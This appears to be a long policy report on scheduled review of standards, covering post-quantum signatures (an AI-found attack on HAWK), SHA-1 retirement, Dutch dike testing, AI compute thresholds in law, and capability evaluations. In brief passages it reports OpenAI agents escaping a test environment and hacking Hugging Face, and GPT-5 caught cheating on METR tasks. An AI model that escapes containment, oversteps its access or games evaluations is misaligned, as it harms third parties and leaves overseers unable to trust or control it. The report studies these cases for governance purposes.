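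The new signatures are large. Regenscheid (2026) lists 2,420 bytes for a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the 2024 standards, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. In 2022 NIST invited more designs, partly in case the mathematics behind its first choices failed. HAWK, an unusually efficient candidate, became one of nine to reach the third round on 14 May 2026, although NIST had said that its "relatively novel security assumptions" needed more study.

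HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It starts with a simple lattice and disguises it. An attacker who can undo the disguise can sign messages as the owner. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice could reduce the task of undoing the disguise to a problem with at most half as many dimensions. The work needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving that number reduces the work to roughly its square root. They did not find a usable symmetry in HAWK.

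Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a cryptographic attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several copies of the model working together, reading the literature and running calculations. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The human in charge was not a lattice specialist and mainly advised on organising the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

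The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to recover a secret key.

| Version of HAWK | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a practice target) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

For the practice target, this is a roughly 67-million-fold reduction, and the attack should take less than four hours on one large server. The versions meant for real use remain impractical to break. Anthropic described the result as effectively halving HAWK's key strength. That fairly describes the reduced lattice problem but overstates the fall in the two larger estimates.

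Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published its findings on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Larger keys would have restored its security but removed the efficiency that was its main attraction. Another candidate, SIKE, failed much more completely when an attack broke it in an hour on a laptop.

Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), he argued that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, and that a human reached similar results later that week. The attack was therefore a smaller advance than its price and the hours it took suggest. Still, a non-specialist with an AI model took only days to find a step that experts had missed during two years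 of official review.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that if AI models are about to become good at breaking codes, it is better that they do so while governments are still choosing new ones. But people have to check what the models produce. The attack on HAWK was easy to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. In the same project, Claude took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

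### How far this was a success

Google wanted the web to stop using SHA-1 before anyone publicly broke it, but the browser makers only partly managed this. Chrome began refusing SHA-1 certificates weeks before the collision, but Firefox did not refuse them for all its users until the day after, and Microsoft missed its February date and followed in May. CWI and Google (2017) concluded in their press release on the collision that "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". That is fair, because most of the twelve-year delay came before anyone with the power to refuse SHA-1 had set a date for doing so. Once Google published a schedule, the main browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 in less than three years. No forged website certificate based on a SHA-1 collision is publicly known, so the delay may have done little harm, but the people responsible could not have counted on that.

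Retiring HAWK was a clearer success, but it was also easier. Its designers could withdraw it in a day because no bank or browser used it. If a similar attack hit a standard already in use, replacing that standard would take years, and AI may leave less time between the first warning and a practical attack than SHA-1's users had.

Devices that nobody can update are the largest remaining problem. Peter Bowen suggested in the First Data discussion that, with hindsight, authorities should have created separate credentials for them, so that an old terminal endangered only its own users. Others replied that manufacturers should not sell such devices. The quantum transition will be harder for these devices than the move away from SHA-1 was, because the new keys and signatures need more memory. A device installed in 2026 with RSA built into its chips and a fifteen-year working life would still be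 in use in 2041, six years after NIST's ban.

That ban applies to federal systems, and most other devices don't connect to services through a browser, so browser makers can't block their outdated connections. A payment processor could refuse connections from outdated terminals, but it would be turning away its own customers. First Data twice asked for more time instead of cutting those terminals off.

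## Dutch flood defences: a safety test renewed on a legal schedule

NIST retires old encryption methods by giving them an end date. Dutch law instead requires dike managers to retest their dikes at least every twelve years. The government also re-examines the standards for dikes and updates the testing methods. This is scheduled review, a legal duty to re-examine a rule or test at fixed intervals, without automatic expiry. The Netherlands has kept fairly close to its testing schedule since the 1990s, but has been much slower to strengthen the dikes that fail the tests.

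More than half of the Netherlands could flood from the sea, the large rivers or the lakes, and about a quarter lies below sea level. Its main defences are about 3,500 kilometres of dikes, dunes, dams and storm surge barriers. Twenty-one regional water boards manage most of them, and Rijkswaterstaat, the national waterways agency, manages the rest.

### One round of testing

The law divides these defences into 237 segments and gives nearly all of them a maximum yearly chance of flooding, for example 1 in 1,000. Most also have a stricter alert value, usually a third of that chance, or 1 in 3,000 in this example. A dike that has weakened past its alert value still meets the standard, but its manager should start preparing repairs so that they finish in time.

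The Dutch environment and transport inspectorate, ILT, supervises the testing. ILT's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023) describes the round that ended in December 2022. The infrastructure minister issued a regulation on which water levels and waves to assume, how to calculate a dike's strength and how to report the result. Managers then tested their own dikes with official methods and software, and ILT checked their work. ILT found problems in two-thirds of the draft reports, from small flaws to departures from the regulation, and the managers corrected them.

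Each segment gets a single grade, which depends on its weakest point or a combination of weak points, so one bad lock can give many kilometres of otherwise sound dike a failing grade. After a failing grade, the manager has to keep the segment as safe as it can, for instance through extra maintenance or sandbag plans. The manager usually also applies to the national reinforcement programme, which in principle gives priority to the segments with the worst grades. The state and the water boards each pay half of the programme's cost through a joint account, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament. The infrastructure ministry, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2023), put their combined contribution at €450 million a year.

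A water board that reports a weak dike can get money to help strengthen it, so it has much less reason to hide the problem than carmakers had to hide what their diesels emitted on the road. Carmakers faced the cost of better exhaust equipment if regulators found out. A water board might be tempted to exaggerate a dike's weakness instead, which is one reason to have an inspectorate. The board can get the money only if the inspectorate has declared that the board followed the testing rules.

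The current round runs from 2023 to 2034 and the next from 2035 to 2046. For the current round, the ministry wrote a new regulation and improved the toolkit, which it plans to update periodically with new knowledge before the round ends. Every twelve years it also evaluates whether the standards themselves are still appropriate.

### From water levels to floods

On 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Judge and Petersen's *Planned Adaptive Regulation* puts the cost at about 10 percent of the country's GDP. A government committee then proposed standards based on how often the water was expected to reach a given height. For the coast of central Holland, it chose a height expected once in 10,000 years.

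By the late 1990s, the law also required managers to test their defences every five years. *Landelijke Rapportage Toetsing 2006* explains that a defence could pass, fail or, if there was too little information, receive no verdict. Managers reported in 2001, 2006 and 2011. The 2011 results were incomplete, so the inspectorate (ILT) agreed to an extension and published the rest in *Verlengde derde toets primaire waterkeringen* (2013). Lawmakers have since lengthened the interval to twelve years, which makes the schedule easier to keep.

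The old standards specified the water level and waves that a dike had to withstand. Engineers did check its strength, but the number in the law described only how often such water would occur. A dike can fail at a lower level, for example through piping, in which water seeps underneath and carries sand away. It may also survive a higher one. Since 2017, the standard has been the chance of an actual flood, which engineers estimate by adding up the possibilities:

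P(flood) = sum of P(water level) × P(dike fails at that level)

This table uses invented figures for a dike that is high enough for a level the river exceeds once in 1,000 years.

| Highest water in a year | Chance of that water | Chance that the dike fails | Chance of flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 levels | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels | 0.9% | 5% | 0.045% |
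| Above the 1-in-1,000 level | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% |

The total risk is 0.15 percent a year, or about 1 in 670. More than half of it comes from water levels that the dike is high enough to hold back.

The government also changed how it decides what chance of flooding is acceptable. By 2050, nobody behind the dikes should face a risk of dying in a flood of more than 1 in 100,000 a year. In simplified form, this means

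P(flood) × share of people still there × share of those who die ≤ 1/100,000.

If half the residents can't leave in time and 2 percent of those left behind would die, the dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years. If only a tenth can't leave in time, the limit is once in 200 years. The law sets stricter limits where a flood could kill large groups, cause great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

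*Planned Adaptation in Design and Testing of Critical Infrastructure* (Petersen and Bloemen, 2015) uses Dutch flood safety as a case of planned adaptation, in which regulators schedule revisions of their own rules because they expect circumstances to change. The climate, the number of people behind the dikes and the value of the property there all change in ways that are hard to predict.

### Comparing old and new results

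European regulators used a ratio to convert carmakers' old CO2 targets to the new emissions test. The Dutch could not do this with their dike results, because the old test gave a whole ring of dikes a single pass or fail, while the new one grades each segment on a five-step scale. The ministry and the water boards instead agreed to treat the first round under the new standards as a learning period. They also had until 2050 to bring every segment up to standard, so a dike that failed only the new test did not need immediate rebuilding.

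Under a transitional rule, managers could give a segment an A, the second-best grade, before it was reinforced if they had begun planning the work and it was due to enter the programme within two years. Some of the new grades were therefore better than the segments' condition justified.

The new calculations also produced some results that dike managers didn't believe. The worst grade, D, means that the estimated chance of flooding is more than 30 times the legal maximum. For a segment with a limit of 1 in 1,000, that is over 3 percent a year, or at least an even chance of a flood within 23 years. Several managers told the inspectorate that they accepted the grade but not the calculated probability. The ministry asked the Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid, a network of flood-safety experts, for advice. The network later re-examined individual segments in *Analyse grote overstromingskansen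 LBO-1*.

The ministry attributes the surprisingly high figures partly to limited models and cautious assumptions. The inspectorate says dikes often prove stronger than expected when engineers refine the calculations. Some of the apparent backlog may therefore disappear in the second round.

But the new test also exposed weaknesses. An earlier programme, Room for the River, had widened rivers to lower their water levels, mainly because the dikes were too low. With newer knowledge, engineers found that many dikes along those rivers were also too weak.

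### The 2022 results and the backlog

Managers received the new toolkit only in 2017, so they had six years instead of twelve to grade every segment. They met the deadline of 31 December 2022 but marked 49 grades as provisional, to be settled by 2028.

| Grade | Estimated chance of flooding | Segments | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | Less than 1/30 of the alert value | 7 | 128 |
| A | Within the alert value | 60 | 588 |
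| B | Above the alert value but within the legal maximum | 24 | 158 |
| C | Up to 30 times the legal maximum | 85 | 1,372 |
| D | More than 30 times the legal maximum | 61 | 1,227 |

Of the 237 segments, 62 percent fell below the standard. They account for three-quarters of the total length, but managers estimated that just under 2,000 kilometres needed work, because one weak point can put a whole segment below the standard. The standards are also based on the population, economy and climate expected in 2050. The government's Deltaprogramma estimates that 80 percent of people behind the dikes already had the basic level of protection in 2020.

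Reinforcement is much further behind. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026) reports that, after ten years of the current programme, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres needing reinforcement met the standard. The ministry did not explain why this total was so much lower than its 2023 estimate. Managers have averaged 23 kilometres a year so far, and at that pace they would finish around 2077. To finish the other 1,170 kilometres by the start of 2050, they must complete about 49 a year. The pace should rise because much of the first decade went on preparation, but the ministry also reported missed milestones and costs rising faster than inflation.

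An older programme shows how long the work can take. It began in 2007 and covers 362 kilometres of defences. According to a progress report to the Tweede Kamer (2025), 86 of its 87 projects were complete by early 2025, and the last, a dike between Hoorn and Amsterdam, was due in 2027. Over those twenty years, managers will have completed two national rounds of testing and the government will have replaced the standard.

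In 2014, consultants and officials expected the whole task to cost between €8.5 billion and €13.8 billion. By 2023 the estimate was €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion, with an average of about €24 billion. The state and water boards were due to contribute €12.6 billion by 2050. At the estimated average of €12.1 million per kilometre, that would pay for about 1,040 kilometres, roughly half the length then thought necessary.

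The government told the Tweede Kamer that reinforcement was generally on schedule for 2050, which seems optimistic. In September 2026, delta commissioner Co Verdaas, who oversees the national water programme, called for the country to at least double its spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing from about 1 percent of GDP (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026). He also wanted the country to start preparing to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.

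### When the review loosens a standard

The first twelve-yearly evaluation of the standards found no reason to change most of them, but identified 36 segments where a change was worth considering. In January 2026 the ministry announced that it intended to relax the standards for eleven of these segments. On the island of Schiermonnikoog, the maximum allowed yearly chance of flooding would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which would remove most of the need for a planned reinforcement. The ministry explained that the 2017 standards had underestimated how many people could reach safety in time, particularly on the islands, and that newer flood simulations predicted fewer deaths in some areas.

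Officials in the north wanted a separate standard for the islands. The minister refused, arguing that the whole country should use the same method and that unnecessary work in one place takes money from dikes elsewhere. The water boards accepted the method but complained that the ministry had involved them too late and that the method would be hard to explain to residents.

The changes follow from the 1-in-100,000 rule, so they are not simply a way to shrink the backlog. Still, relaxing a standard is far cheaper than rebuilding a dike, and a government short of money has a reason to look harder for standards that are too strict than for those that are too lax. Managers had just reinforced several of the segments to the stricter standard. The ministry points out that those dikes will now last longer before they need more work, but an earlier review might have saved some of the expense.

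### Why the testing schedule held

Testing a dike takes engineers, data and software, while rebuilding one also takes land, permits and contractors. A testing schedule is therefore easier to keep than a rebuilding schedule. Responsibility is also unusually clear. One minister issues the testing rules, the inspectorate supervises on the minister's behalf, and the state pays half the cost of the programme. The European emissions rules, by contrast, had to get through votes by national governments and a working group with many carmakers in it. Water boards, unlike carmakers, are public bodies with no product to sell.

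Dedicated funding has helped too. The FAA depends on annual budgets, whereas Dutch law fixes the contributions to dike reinforcement until 2028. A dike that fails the test therefore joins a queue for reinforcement that has dedicated funding. But the contributions do not grow when the test finds more weak dikes, and the ministry expects that changing the funding law would take about two years.

It is harder to tell how much safer the system has made people. The Netherlands has had no flood like that of 1953 in the 73 years since, but even if the chance of one had been 1 in 100 each year, the country would have had a 48 percent chance of avoiding one for that long. With hazards this rare, managers can't rely on experience to find out that their test is out of date.

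They can usually wait for the next round, though, because the sea rises only a few centimetres in twelve years. Knowledge about dikes has changed faster, so the toolkit is now updated during a round. Changing a standard still takes about 18 months, according to a briefing note by the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2026), but that is a small part of a twelve-year round.

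## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use a fixed amount of training compute to decide which AI models and developers have extra legal duties. But the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may fall about fifteenfold in 18 months, the time the Dutch government needs to change a dike standard. Figures from one leading developer suggest that some of the most capable models already fall below the American threshold.

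### What the laws count

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers estimate how many of them it takes to train a typical language model with the formula

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 10²⁶ operations. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.)

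A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware. Suppose it has 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they take 10 million seconds, or 116 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. They reach 10²⁵ in less than 12 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the longer run costs about $140 million.

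*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the features that make computing easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, so they are hard to hide. Governments can restrict who gets the chips, and the number of operations gives a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. Developers also plan their computing budgets in advance, so they usually know before training whether a law will apply. They can't learn this from a capability test, which can't be run until there is a model to test.

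California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between them by precision. Chips calculate at least twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so two developers with the same count may have used very different amounts of hardware.

### Who can change the numbers

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators were already using the same number. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act now include it. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

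| Law | Number | Who can change it | Procedure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the member states can block | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | State legislature | New law | Official advice every year, but no date for a decision |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | State legislature | New law | No date for a decision |

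The AI Act tells the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act, a rule that the Commission makes with powers lawmakers have given it. The Commission must do this when necessary to keep up with technical progress, including better algorithms. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for the adjustment. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

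California's threshold counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. A company that has trained, or started training, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties.

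The California Department of Technology can't change these definitions itself, but by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the legislature on whether to update them, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. California's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with approval from a new board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. By September, only the advisory role remained, according to another Assembly analysis. There is a reasonable case for leaving updates to the legislature, since deciding which companies a law covers is a political choice. But the legislature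 then has to pass a bill each time the number goes out of date.

Congress may also set a training-compute threshold. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Washington with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

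In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would set minimum national rules and recognise a new category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Both bills are still proposals. If Congress adopts a definition, California's department must align its advice with that definition as far as the state law's purposes allow, so a federal threshold could spread to the states.

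### Capable models below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure also covers reinforcement learning, according to a social media clarification cited in the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). It is therefore close to the total that California counts.

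SB 53 may still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the line is enough to make the company a frontier developer. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the same discussion guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the line. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new model above 10²⁶. Anthropic could release a Claude model below that line without a report, even if the model were the best in the world at something dangerous. It could still publish the same information voluntarily. A rival whose models all stayed below the line would have no duties under the law.

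When SB 53 passed, the expected problem was the opposite. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and growing investment could push more models over the threshold and bring more developers under the law. That may still happen at other companies.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. Four days earlier, Sacks had criticised the 10²⁵ threshold as about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The 10²⁷ figure may be right for some developers, but it is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Lawmakers chose computing as the measure partly because it seemed hard to dispute, but outsiders have to guess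 at a number that only the developer can easily count. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States under Biden's order all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent way to check them.

### A sixfold gain every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. They improve the design of the model, choose better training data and waste fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the operations needed after t years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today are

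10²⁶ / 6ᵗ.

That is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, falling below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. That is also the time between the signing of SB 53 and California's first official advice on whether to update it.

Legislation adds to the delay. If the department recommended the right threshold on 1 January 2027, and the legislature passed it that autumn to take effect at the start of 2028, it would be six times too high by the time it took effect.

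A legislature could lower the threshold every year to match, but this would bring in more and more companies. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many are above each level, so this table uses invented figures. It assumes that ten firms exceed 10²⁶ now, and that the number of firms roughly triples each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten:

firms covered = 10 × √(10²⁶ / threshold).

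The last column also assumes that every firm's training runs grow fourfold a year, which is the rate Ansari gives for frontier systems.

| Years from now | Threshold | Firms covered if training runs stay the same size | Firms covered if runs grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 24 | 49 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 60 | 240 |

Sacks's worry about start-ups is therefore reasonable if the threshold keeps falling. California's revenue test would exempt most of them from the heavier duties, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged this in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

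The sixfold efficiency gain is an average, and small developers may gain less. Some methods work much better in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret. A start-up with a tenth of the computing power may therefore take longer than 15 months to match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations.

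Lawmakers also have to decide what the threshold is for. If the aim is to regulate models with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing to achieve. If the aim is to regulate the few leading companies, it should usually rise as they build bigger models. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, which fits the second aim. But according to Kaplan's figures, a model can now be at the frontier with less computing than the American threshold, so raising that threshold would exclude more of the leading models as well as more of the dangerous ones.

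### Computing power spent after training

Efficiency is only part of the problem, because developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same average prediction error, or loss, in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining. Anthropic attributes such differences to reinforcement learning, though it did not test all the models in the same way.

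California counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, which is sensible but makes the total harder to know in advance. A developer might use 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and stay below the threshold. If it uses another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning months later, the same model exceeds the threshold.

None of the thresholds counts the computing that a model uses once people put it to work. A user can have it reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 10 percent of its attempts, and the user can check whether each one works. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

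1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent,

without a single extra training operation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that extra computing at this stage could let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, and the user pays for the extra computing every time. Still, a determined attacker may need to succeed only once.

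Ansari lists other ways to build a capable model while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning someone else's smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A developer near the threshold can also stop training early. One that had planned 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations would lose very little by cutting the run by a tenth. Carmakers made similar adjustments when they prepared their cars to do well in the old emissions test.

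### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a regulator can't examine every AI model in the world and needs a quick way to set most of them aside. Few of them think the thresholds measure danger well. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10²² operations knows at once that it is a thousand times below the EU's threshold, without paying for tests or lawyers to prove it. Ansari criticizes relying on training thresholds alone but still considers them useful for this first selection. Computing also remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, in Kaplan's words, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

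The EU's lower threshold is better suited than California's to screening for dangerous models. A low threshold makes developers of some harmless models spend time and money on compliance, but a high one misses some dangerous models, and the regulator may never find out because the law doesn't require anyone to report on them. Regulators could reduce this problem by examining a few models below the threshold each year to see whether any should have been covered.

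A filter also can't make up for weak duties on the developers it covers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That threshold depends on how serious an incident is, so a better count of training operations would not have made this one reportable.

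### Replacing or supplementing the count

Some legislators prefer to set thresholds by how much a company spends. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easier to check than a count of operations because companies already keep accounts that auditors examine. A spending threshold also covers a developer that trains many medium-sized models. At the prices used earlier, ten models of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $280 million, but none would come near 10²⁶.

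A threshold based on the cost of each model would go out of date as fast as one based on compute if, for example, a training run that costs $140 million today costs a sixth as much next year, or about $23 million. A threshold based on a company's total spending should last longer, because leading developers have so far used the savings from cheaper training to train more and better models. But it would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply, and it might cover a rich firm whose models were harmless.

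Lawmakers can combine several of these measures. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff, alongside the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would let a commission adjust the compute threshold by regulation, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

A more direct approach is to regulate models according to what they can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, so limiting it would fix part of the problem with counting operations. Kaplan replied that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more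 reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measure the danger more directly than a count of operations, but the results come later and people can dispute them, and capability tests also go out of date.

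The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can consider factors such as the model's abilities and how many businesses use it. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The threshold therefore creates only a presumption, so an outdated number does less damage than it would in California. But designation depends on officials noticing the right model in time and being willing to defend their decision against a company that knows far more about the model.

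### Where lock-in could come from

The number is the easiest part of a compute threshold to change. It takes up one line in a definition, and a developer needs no new equipment to compare its training run with a different number.

The procedures for updating the thresholds are more of an obstacle. The AI Act requires the threshold to be adjusted "when necessary" but sets no deadline, and the EU's 2007 law on car emissions had the same weakness. California sets a deadline for advice but none for acting on it. In both places, officials could keep an outdated threshold for years without breaking any rule.

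The choice of measure is probably the greatest long-term risk. When California's department reviews the definitions, it has to consider whether developers can tell early if they are covered, whether the answer is simple to work out and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of training operations does well on the first two. It is hard for outsiders to verify, but a regulator can at least ask for records, whereas a capability test requires access to the model and agreement on what to test. The department may keep recommending new compute thresholds after compute has stopped working as a measure, because every replacement looks more complicated.

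It must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. The Reason Foundation wants states to keep their definitions aligned so that developers don't face a dozen sets of rules. That would save companies money but make each state more reluctant to change its measure alone, like the hundred users of the old system in the earlier example. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, found that New York and Illinois had already followed California's approach. The report predicts that California's early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

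More duties may soon depend on these definitions. Hashim and colleagues report that California's November 2026 proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. If the state applies them only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, companies will have more reason to stay below that threshold and to oppose any change that would put them above it.

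The computing threshold isn't locked in yet by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, because nobody has shown that a better measure would work in law. It is also still easy to abandon, but that would change if governments built equipment around it. Some researchers want AI chips to count their own operations, so that inspectors could verify a treaty limiting large training runs. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Governments that had waited that long would have a strong reason to keep counting operations, even if the count was no longer a good guide to what a model could do.

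## Tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Regulators who doubt that training compute is a good guide to danger can instead look at capability tests of the finished model, such as tests of whether it can break into a computer network. AI companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, under published policies called safety frameworks.

Europe kept its old emissions test for decades, but a capability test can become saturated in about a year. The best models then score so high that testers can no longer use the test to distinguish between them or to estimate the upper limit of their ability. Testers know this and keep writing new tests. The policies, charts and thresholds that other people base on the old tests are more likely than the tests themselves to stay in use too long.

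### From a set of tasks to a decision

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs one of the most widely quoted tests of how much work a model can do by itself. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and measures difficulty by how long they take.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a test runs. Testers first connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work. They adjust the scaffold on a small practice set, because a poor one can make a capable model look weak. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 attempts. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, in which a model gets the score without doing the work. According to METR's *Progress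 Report June-August 2025*, such checks caught OpenAI's GPT-5 cheating many times. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50 percent. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of 4-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour ones. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model takes, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people timed are new to the work, like freelancers on their first day, so an employee who knew the project would need less time.

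A safety framework connects results like these to safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out that level, and that it had increased its testing of safeguards and security controls.

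Ruling out a dangerous capability takes more than a few failed attempts. A model with a 26 percent chance of success on each attempt at a task would still fail ten in a row about one time in twenty, and an attacker can keep trying. Testers therefore prefer to show that a model fails at a task clearly easier than the dangerous one. Once the model succeeds at the easier task, they have to find a harder one or assume that it has the dangerous capability.

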